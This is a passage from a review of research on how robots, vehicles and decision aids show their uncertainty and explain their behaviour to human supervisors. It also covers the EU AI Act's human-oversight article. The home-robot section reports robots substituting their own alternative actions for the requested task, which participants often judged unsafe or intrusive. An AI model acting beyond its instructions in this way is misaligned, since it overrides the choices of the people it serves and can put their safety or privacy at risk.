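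Half of the participants saw the robot's confidence on a small screen attached to the arm, as a set of pill-box icons with a share highlighted to match the confidence and no number. The other half had to judge it from the arm's movement. The arm hovered above the box for up to 6 seconds, then took 5 to 10 seconds to carry it to the package, and both times were longer when confidence was lower. At confidence *c*, it hovered for 6 × (1 − *c*) seconds and carried the box for 5 + 5 × (1 − *c*) seconds.

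| Confidence | Wait | Journey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 s | 9.0 s | 13.8 s |
| 90% | 0.6 s | 5.5 s | 6.1 s |
| 95% | 0.3 s | 5.25 s | 5.55 s |
| 100% | 0 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |

This rule makes low confidence obvious, but 95% confidence differs from 100% by only about half a second. A pilot study suggested that people could not see such small differences. Sixty people online watched clips of six kinds of display, about ten people for each kind, and sorted the clips by level of confidence. The table shows how often they were right with the two displays the researchers then used.

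| Display | Low (16–23%) | High (91–98%) | Full (100%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icons | 83% | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| Movement | 97% | 53% | 50% | 67% |

Movement was the better signal of low confidence. At the other two levels, people scored about as well as they would have by recognising that confidence was not low and then guessing between the two.

In the main experiment, each person packed three rounds of ten packages. The arm's confidence was mostly 15–25% in one round, mostly 90–99% in another and always 100% in the third. In the low-confidence and high-confidence rounds, two of the ten packages had a confidence from the other round's range. Because defective pills could harm someone, Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the arm's confidence was 100%.

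People who saw movement shipped an average of 7.0 packages per round, while people who saw icons shipped 4.7. Someone who followed the rule perfectly would have shipped ten in one round and none in the other two, an average of 3.3. Both groups therefore shipped too many overall, but whether an extra package was a mistake depended on the round.

| Round | Correct number to ship | Average shipped (both groups) | Meaning of an extra package shipped |
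|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 10 | 8.4 | A correct decision |
| Mostly 90–99% | 0 | 7.2 | An error, usually with a small risk of defective pills |
| Mostly 15–25% | 0 | 1.9 | An error, usually with a large risk |

In the 100% round, movement led to better decisions. Twelve of the 18 people who saw it shipped all ten packages, compared with 7 of the 18 who saw icons. Six people in the icon group changed their minds about a package during that round, and nobody in the movement group did.

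But the 100% round accounts for less than half of the extra packages the movement group shipped. Over all three rounds, the movement group shipped about 21 packages each and the icon group about 14, a difference of roughly seven. In the 100% round, the two groups together averaged 8.4, so even if the movement group had shipped all ten, the icon group would have shipped 6.8, a difference of at most 3.2. The other extra packages should have gone for testing. Most of these errors were probably in the 90–99% round, because participants shipped an average of 1.9 packages in the low-confidence round, close to the number of high-confidence packages it contained.

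The researchers decided which rule counted as correct, but participants chose their own limits. Most people in the icon group described a threshold, typically between 90% and 95%. Someone who shipped a box at 96% may have read the icons correctly and accepted the risk. Testing also carried no penalty in the experiment. The shipping figures therefore reflect both how well people read the signal and how much risk they would accept.

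In their written answers, people in the movement group described the robot as either confident or not, and none mentioned a threshold. Several people in the icon group became suspicious when the robot showed 100% every time, and one wrote that it "seemed too confident". Fewer people in the movement group reacted this way, perhaps because the arm moved normally when the robot was fully confident. Some people in the icon group wanted to know how the robot arrived at its confidence. One person in the movement group assumed that the robot would not pack a box it had no confidence in, and so may have given more weight to the packing than to the hesitation before it.

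Neither the display nor the level of confidence significantly affected trust in the robot, though a study of 36 people could easily miss a small effect. The two groups also gave the same average rating (1.68) for transparency, or how well they felt they understood the robot, even though the icons distinguished levels of confidence that the movement did not. These ratings were lower in the low-confidence round (1.54) than in the high-confidence round (1.83). Schömbs and colleagues recommend adding an explanation when a robot's confidence is low.

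After each round, participants also estimated the robot's average certainty. In the 100% round, the average estimate was 88% with movement and 76% with icons. However, the question asked for the robot's "average uncertainty", so some participants may have given a low figure because they thought the robot was certain.

### Newer work on hesitant movement

A robot may show what kind of doubt it has through movements more varied than a pause. Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, divided a robot arm's motion into movement towards or away from its target, which shows commitment, and movement around the target, which shows that the robot is gathering information. They used these, along with pauses and small twists, to design four behaviours. Fifty-five people watched animations of all four and labelled each as confident, curious, hesitant, fearful, none of these or something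 else.

| Intended label | Situation it represents | Main movements | People who chose it (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Complete, consistent information | Direct approach with one pause | 47 |
| Curious | Missing information | Looks from side to side while approaching | 29 |
| Hesitant | Conflicting information | Slow approach, five pauses, three slow retreats | 34 |
| Fearful | Possible danger | Four pauses, one sudden retreat, shivering | 38 |

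People chose the intended label most often for each of the four animations. But they saw all four together, so they could have matched some by elimination. Fourteen people labelled the hesitant arm as fearful, and 13 labelled the curious arm as hesitant. Mistaking hesitation for fear could matter because a supervisor might stop a robot that seems to have detected a danger, but let one with conflicting readings look again.

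Bector and colleagues then changed one feature of a movement at a time and asked which version expressed the state more strongly. Thirteen of the 20 changes made a significant difference. Adding retreats had the clearest effect. Fifty-four people judged the arm with more retreats to be more hesitant, and one chose the other version. Longer pauses and a slower approach made the hesitant arm look more hesitant and the fearful arm look more fearful, but had no clear effect on how curious the curious arm looked. A longer pause can therefore strengthen an impression created by other movements, but it does little to show which kind of doubt the robot has.

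Designers set these movements by hand, and the system cannot yet choose them from a robot's real uncertainty. *Dance2Hesitate* (Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues, 2026) provides examples from which a robot might learn to hesitate. Eleven dancers guided a robot arm by hand towards a tower of wooden blocks, showing slight, significant or extreme hesitancy (66 recordings). Fourteen dancers, including these 11, also made the same reach with their own arms (84 recordings) and showed extreme hesitancy with their whole bodies (70 recordings).

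Every reach had the same start and target, so differences between the three levels should mostly reflect hesitancy. The researchers suggest using the data to build a "hesitancy slider" that adjusts how unsure a robot looks. But the labels record how hesitant the dancers meant to look, and the researchers did not test whether observers could tell the levels apart.

### What a pause leaves out

Movement can sometimes show what a robot is unsure about. A robot that does not know which of two bowls a person wants could reach towards one and then the other. Bector and colleagues also describe earlier work by Kwon and colleagues, who generated movements that show what a robot is trying to do and what physically prevents it. Both approaches depend on the person being able to see the alternatives or the obstacle.

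A vehicle's reasons for spiralling are harder to express through movement. A GPS fix and a transit to safe depth both begin with the same climb, and slowing down would show the supervisor at most that the software was unsure, but not which explanations it was considering or how likely each was. When a robot is beside a person, its hesitation may work best as a prompt for the person to ask a question, which the robot then answers by listing the possible explanations.

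Hesitation also takes time. Under the timing rule in the pill experiment, a box at 20% confidence takes 8.8 seconds longer than a box at 100%, so ten boxes at 20% add 88 seconds. A screen can show the same uncertainty while the arm moves at its normal speed.

Bangalore Raghu and colleagues point out that people may see a pause as caution in one setting and as a malfunction or an obstruction in another. A pause can also look like politeness. Bector and colleagues describe research by Moon and colleagues in which a robot arm copied the way people hesitate when they and someone else reach for the same object. A worker who has learned to take hesitation as an invitation to go first could misread a robot that has stopped because it cannot identify the object.

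A supervisor on shore misses most of these cues. A paused vehicle would appear on the map as a stationary marker, and a break in the acoustic link could look the same. Any other movement meant to express doubt would give the supervisor one more unexplained manoeuvre to ask about. Someone watching several robots on camera could also miss a two-second hesitation, whereas a written message stays on the screen. An animated face or a hesitant voice in the control room could restore some of the cues, but it would tell the supervisor less than MIRIAM's "medium" label, because the label comes with a named reason.

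## How the domain and the cost of error change the choice

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expected the best balance between certainty and coverage to differ between domains. However, high stakes do not clearly favour either giving only the certain reasons for a robot's behaviour or listing all the possible ones. When a mistake could destroy a vehicle, stating a false reason or distracting the supervisor with an unlikely one does more harm, but so does leaving out the true reason.

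### Weighing each explanation by the loss it could prevent

Designers could deal with this by testing each candidate explanation separately. Let *p* be the probability that the explanation is right, *L* the loss that the supervisor could avoid by knowing about it, and *A* the cost of the attention it takes. The software shows the explanation if

*p* × *L* > *A*

The table applies this rule to the spiralling vehicle, using invented figures and an attention cost of 10.

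| Candidate explanation | Probability | Loss avoided by knowing | Product | Show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS fix (the supervisor could warn a nearby boat) | 0.60 | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| Transit to safe depth | 0.35 | 5 | 1.75 | No |
| Fault | 0.05 | 1,000 | 50 | Yes |

An 80% probability threshold would hide all three explanations. A list of the two most likely would include the harmless transit and omit the fault. Both methods go wrong because they are based only on probability, even though knowing about the fault could save 200 times as much as knowing about the transit.

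Dividing *A* by *L* gives the lowest probability at which each explanation is worth showing, which is 20% for the GPS fix and 1% for the fault. The transit would not be worth showing even if it were certain, because the burden of reading about it outweighs the benefit of knowing about it. The threshold for the fault is low enough that the software would still show the fault if it mistakenly put the chance at 1.25% instead of 5%.

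The loss a supervisor can avoid by knowing about a fault may be smaller than the harm the fault causes. If a jammed fin will sink the vehicle whatever anyone does, telling the supervisor about it prevents no loss. The same is true if the supervisor would take the same action under every explanation.

The rule also leaves out the harm done when a supervisor acts on a false explanation. Suppose a supervisor who reads about a possible fault always aborts the mission, and a needless abort causes a loss of *F*. Showing the fault is then worthwhile only if *p* × *L* > *A* + (1 − *p*) × *F*. The software should still show the fault if *F* is 20, which makes the right-hand side 29, but not if *F* is 60, which makes it 67. A supervisor who also sees the 5% probability may check the motor readings before aborting, which would make showing the fault much less risky.

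Another weakness is that the rule tests each explanation separately, so twenty remote faults could all pass and together make the likely reason hard to find. And if the software often warns of faults with a 5% probability, 19 in 20 of those warnings will be false. The alarm experiments suggest that people would learn to ignore them, so the rule should also count the loss of attention to later warnings.

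In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020), people searched buildings with a scouting robot, much as in the 2016 scouting experiment. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Light armour was therefore faster on average only if the chance of gunmen was below 20%.

Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. When it reported no gunmen, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen inside, so heavy armour was the better choice whatever the robot reported. Always following the robot's report would lose an average of 8 seconds per building, compared with 7 for always wearing heavy armour and 5 for always knowing the truth. The report alone was therefore useless to anyone who knew these odds, but the participants did not know how often the robot was wrong.

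Akash and colleagues found that people made the best decisions, but took the longest, when the robot also showed a danger reading from its sensors and seven thermal images from inside the building. For a person who would otherwise obey the robot, looking at further evidence could be worth taking up to 3 seconds per building.

### Icing aids for pilots

Ice on the wings or tail can make an aircraft stall, and the two cases call for largely opposite responses. A pilot who accepts the wrong explanation can make the problem worse within seconds.

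In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with an aid that helped them detect and handle icing. All the pilots knew how reliable the aid was overall, and half also saw its continually updated confidence.

Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. This is good evidence that experts can use information about uncertainty in a dangerous situation with little time. But the study compared two ways of describing the aid's reliability, so it supports graded reporting over advice with no current confidence figure. It doesn't show whether the pilots would have done better with a list of possible causes, or with an aid that gave no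 advice when its confidence was low.

In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) compared an aid that described aircraft icing with one that told pilots what to do about it. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, particularly if the aid had given a command or the type of icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder suggested that descriptions may be safer than commands in high-risk domains unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

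The icing results suggest that software for an underwater vehicle should give commands such as "abort the mission" less readily than descriptions such as "it may have a fault", because a supervisor who receives only a description still has to consider whether it fits the situation.

### Cars that show when they are unsure

The most direct test of certain-only reporting is a driving study that used vibrations instead of words. In *Feeling Uncertain*, Driessen (2019) had 14 people drive on a simulated two-lane motorway while wearing a belt with 16 small motors. The belt vibrated in the direction of any vehicle they were approaching or that was approaching them, and more strongly as the time to a possible collision fell.

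Dense fog hid everything more than about 33 metres away. In a tunnel, the car's sensors could detect vehicles beyond that distance but could not identify their lane. One version of the belt gave no signal until the sensors had identified the lane. Another warned the driver earlier, with a vibration that swept back and forth across the possible directions. Driessen also tested the belt on a foggy road outside the tunnel, where the sensors could always identify the lane.

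The table shows how close drivers came to hitting slower vehicles ahead, measured as the shortest time to collision. Longer times are safer.

| What the belt reported | Average shortest time to collision |
|---|---|
| Only vehicles in a known lane | 1.24 seconds |
| Vehicles in an uncertain lane as well | 2.59 seconds |
| All vehicles, with the lane always known | 3.9 seconds |

The early signal helped because it gave drivers more time. At the speeds in the experiment, a driver would reach a slower vehicle 33 metres ahead in about 3 seconds. The uncertain signal began up to 9 seconds before a possible collision, so waiting for certainty used up about two-thirds of the available time.

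This result counts against withholding uncertain information, but even the uncertain signal conveyed with certainty the most important fact, that a vehicle was approaching. It resembled the statement that a spiral has "one of these two" causes, which would pass even a strict threshold. The belt also never gave false alarms, which could have led drivers to ignore it. Drivers did have a lower workload and more time to spare when they knew the lane.

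How useful drivers found an uncertain signal also depended on what they could see for themselves. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated its usefulness at 1.37 in the foggy tunnel, close to the 1.41 they gave the precise signal on the foggy road. In rain that barely affected their view, they rated the uncertain signal at only 0.16. A supervisor on shore who can't see the robot is in a similar position to the drivers in fog, while one who can see it may need fewer of its uncertain reports.

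Other driving experiments tested displays of a self-driving car's overall confidence, with a person who must take over when the car cannot handle a situation. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a symbol of an uncertain face on the dashboard. Drivers who saw it had more time to spare when the automation failed, and trusted the car more. Helldin and colleagues (2013) instead used seven bars. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), drivers who saw the bars took control sooner but trusted the automation less.

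Drivers responded better in both experiments, but the face raised their trust and the bars lowered it. Designers who judged the displays by trust alone would have rejected the bars despite the better responses. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) suggests that trust may have differed because the bars did not show why the car was unsure.

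Showing uncertainty also took attention from other work. Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, had 34 people search for targets on a tablet while a simulated car drove them through fog of varying density. Half saw an animated heartbeat that rose from 50 to 140 beats per minute as visibility worsened. Near the end, the car asked them to take control with 7 seconds left before a collision. The group with the heartbeat took over more safely, but had a higher workload and did worse on the tablet task. For a supervisor with several robots, the equivalent of the tablet task is watching the other robots.

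According to Jansen and colleagues, Ha and colleagues (2020) found that explanations linking a car's action to its cause produced the most trust in low-risk driving, but people preferred no explanation in high-risk driving. This is the best evidence from driving for saying less when the stakes are high. But what people prefer or trust is not always safest, as the face and bar examples show, and a passenger who cannot intervene has less use for an explanation than a supervisor does.

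Newer studies mostly measure how people feel about such displays. Over three days, Jansen and colleagues showed 50 people videos of real drives, with overlays that marked what the car had detected and whether it expected pedestrians to cross, including realistic errors. Trust and perceived safety rose over that time, but participants had mixed reactions to inconsistent detections and predictions. They also wanted to see the car's intended path and be able to intervene. The rise in trust may partly reflect familiarity with the videos, and it does not show that people got better at noticing the car's mistakes.

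*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo and Tran, 2025) compared a confidence percentage with cues from the vehicle's motion as ways to show pedestrians a car's uncertainty. The 26 participants, who crossed a road in virtual reality, found that the percentage conveyed the uncertainty better, and they felt safer with it. Pedestrians have only a moment to decide, so a short time to act does not rule out showing a number.

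### Home robots that change the plan

Errors at home usually do less harm than errors at sea or on the road, but they vary more in kind. In *REX*, Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024) studied robots that do something else when they cannot do what someone asked. They gave each of 162 online participants one of six short stories about such a robot. In one, a robot puts the groceries on the table because another member of the household has told it not to touch the counter.

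Each participant saw, in random order, the robot doing nothing and the robot taking an alternative action with each of three kinds of explanation. Participants found the explanation helpful in 58% of responses when it gave only the type of problem, in 83% when it also gave the reason for the problem, and in 93% when it gave the reason for the robot's choice as well. Even with an explanation, participants did not find every action acceptable.

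| What the robot did | Why people objected | Responses that called the action inappropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the back door for the dogs because it could not walk them | Safety | 65% |
| Cleaned the counter instead of the table, based on the person's routine | Privacy | 37% |
| Took flowers from another vase because it could not reach the garden | Extra work for the person | 52% |

In the other three stories, between 11% and 23% of responses called the action inappropriate.

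Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people who had talked to a physical robot about similar stories, eight for each kind of risk. Most of those who considered safety risks wanted the robot to stop, tell them in detail what was wrong and wait for instructions. When the only risk was a little extra work, people were happy for the robot to act first and give a brief summary, with more detail if they asked. If the consequences could be expensive, such as ruined groceries, they wanted details and some alternatives before it acted. Those who considered privacy risks would let the robot act within limits they had set, but wanted to know where its information came from.

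These answers fit the loss-weighted rule, because people wanted more information when it could help them prevent something serious. But severity was not the only factor. People also wanted details about a privacy risk that seemed tolerable, because they could not guess how the robot knew their routine. Since the robot was always sure of its reasons, the study provides evidence about how much detail to give and when, but not about whether to mention a doubtful reason. The interviewees also only described what they would want, and nobody tested whether that information would improve their decisions.

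### What makes a situation critical

The word "critical" can refer to several features of a situation, and they do not all favour the same policy.

| Feature | What it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Showing serious causes even when they are unlikely, with their probabilities | Mostly argument; the pilots' results support showing confidence |
| Little time to act | A short, early warning, even if some details are uncertain | Measured in driving simulators |
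| Actions that are hard to undo | Showing the serious alternatives before the supervisor acts | Argument and interviews |
| An expert supervisor | Several reasons, briefly worded | Experts' own ratings, without a comparison with novices |
| Many robots per person | Fewer and shorter reports | Argument, supported by research on alarms and workload |

A short time to act favours a single statement, because there is less time to read a list, and an early signal, because there is less time for the software to become certain. The drivers Driessen studied benefited from a signal that was both early and simple. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), drivers who had more than 3.5 seconds to decide whether to take over came close to the choices that best balanced gains and losses, while those with less time decided by intuition. This suggests a rough limit below which reading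 more is unrealistic in a car. The supervisor of an underwater vehicle often has minutes, which is enough to read two or three reasons.

A supervisor who can undo an action does not need to be right the first time. Holding the vehicle at a fixed depth while more messages arrive might do little harm, whatever caused the spiral. If so, the supervisor could do that first, and a full list of explanations would add little at that point. Abandoning a survey is harder to undo, so the supervisor should see any plausible explanation that would make it the wrong choice. The case of the pilots who reversed a failing response also suggests that a change in confidence is worth reporting after someone has acted.

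There is less evidence on expertise than its prominence in the debate suggests. The ratings in the MIRIAM experiment agree with Hastie's remark that experts want every reason but not every detail, though all the participants were experts. The icing experiments suggest that familiarity with the situation matters separately from expertise. Pilots suffered more from wrong advice when the icing was unfamiliar, so even an expert may need more help checking an explanation in a new situation.

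Supervising more robots raises the cost of attention, which can lead software using the loss-weighted rule to hide a serious fault because the supervisor is busy. If supervising six vehicles raises that cost from 10 to 60, the software would no longer show the fault in the earlier example, because showing it is worth only 50. Hiding the fault may be right at that moment, but it also suggests that the supervisor has too many vehicles. The IMPACT experiments do not establish how many is too many, because they varied what the display showed about each plan, not the number of vehicles.

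### Displays that change with the situation

These features can change during a mission, so a fixed policy may suit only part of it. A layered display does not have to show the same amount of information every time. For a spiralling vehicle, it could work as follows.

1. A short alert reports the unexpected climb, the likeliest reason and any serious alternative, such as "Probably a GPS fix; 5% chance of a fault".
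2. If the supervisor asks why, the software lists all the candidates with their probabilities and the evidence for each.
3. If the supervisor asks what would settle the question, the software names the observation that would separate the candidates, such as whether the vehicle stops at 5 metres.

MIRIAM already explains behaviour only in response to questions. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues reasoned that people do not constantly narrate their actions either, but can explain them when asked. An alert can also reach a supervisor who has not noticed that there is anything to ask about.

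Some evidence suggests that an early alert helps. For *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Tekkesinoglu and Kunze (2025) showed 60 people simulated drives online in which the car asked them to take over. In some drives, the car first alerted them that it was uncertain. With the alert, people felt better prepared, understood the reason for the request better and found its timing more appropriate, but they found it only modestly easier to switch from another task. These are ratings from an online simulation, so they are weaker evidence than the drivers' reactions in the fog experiments.

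The main danger of a layered display is that people may never open the second layer. Many of Kornowicz's participants did not always open the evidence they were offered. The first layer should therefore include any cause serious enough to change what the supervisor does. If the alert gave only the most likely reason and put the 5% fault behind a button, a busy supervisor would in effect get certain-only reporting without its high threshold for confidence.

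Software can also adjust the amount of detail itself. Akash and colleagues built a version of the scouting robot that estimated its user's trust and workload, treating agreement with its advice as a sign of trust and slow responses as a sign of high workload. It then chose whether to show its verdict alone, the verdict with a sensor reading, or both plus thermal images.

The choice depended partly on how much time a mistake would waste. Wrongly following a recommendation to wear light armour could waste 20 seconds, so the software tended to show more detail to a person who seemed very trusting. Wrongly following a recommendation to wear heavy armour wasted only 4 seconds, and less detail was usually enough. The designers also set how much correct decisions counted relative to fast ones. When the two counted equally, the software never showed the thermal images, because they slowed people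 down too much.

In tests with another 197 people, the adaptive versions fell between the most and least detailed fixed versions in both speed and quality of decisions. Adaptation let the designers choose a balance between speed and quality, but it did not remove the trade-off. The method also treats agreement with the advice as a sign of trust, although a person may agree because the advice is obviously right.

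Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, propose monitoring how a person uses the system and showing a cue only when the person seems to trust it too much or too little. This should demand less attention than a permanent confidence display, but the system must estimate its own reliability accurately enough to detect misplaced trust.

Any display that changes by itself can also make silence harder to interpret. Driessen considered letting the belt stop signalling when the driver seemed confident, but warned that drivers might then be unable to tell whether it had detected no danger or was withholding a warning. Supervisors could face the same confusion if an interface classed them as experienced and therefore stopped listing faults. A visible note of the current setting, such as "showing serious causes only", would reduce the problem.

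### What standards and laws require

IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2021, sets out levels of transparency for autonomous systems, with separate levels for groups such as users and accident investigators. For users, the lower levels concern documentation and training. Higher levels call for a system that can briefly explain what it has just done when asked, as MIRIAM's "why" answers do, and then for one that can also explain what it would do in a hypothetical situation. These levels cover whether an explanation is available, but designers decide how sure the system must be before giving one.

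Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires designers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context of use.

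Article 14 does not require designers to display a probability, list alternative explanations or stay silent below a threshold. A separate article requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, but in McGuirl and Sarter's study, the group of pilots given an overall accuracy figure had more stalls. A designer could argue for any of the three policies, and the best argument would be a test showing that supervisors notice the system's errors and override them.

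The Act also does not cover every supervised robot. It exempts systems built only for military use, which would include some underwater vehicles. Cars and aircraft come under their own safety laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly, although much of the evidence on showing uncertainty comes from them.

The Act originally scheduled Article 14 to take effect in August 2026 for a list of sensitive uses, such as managing critical infrastructure, and in August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards detailing the requirements were late.
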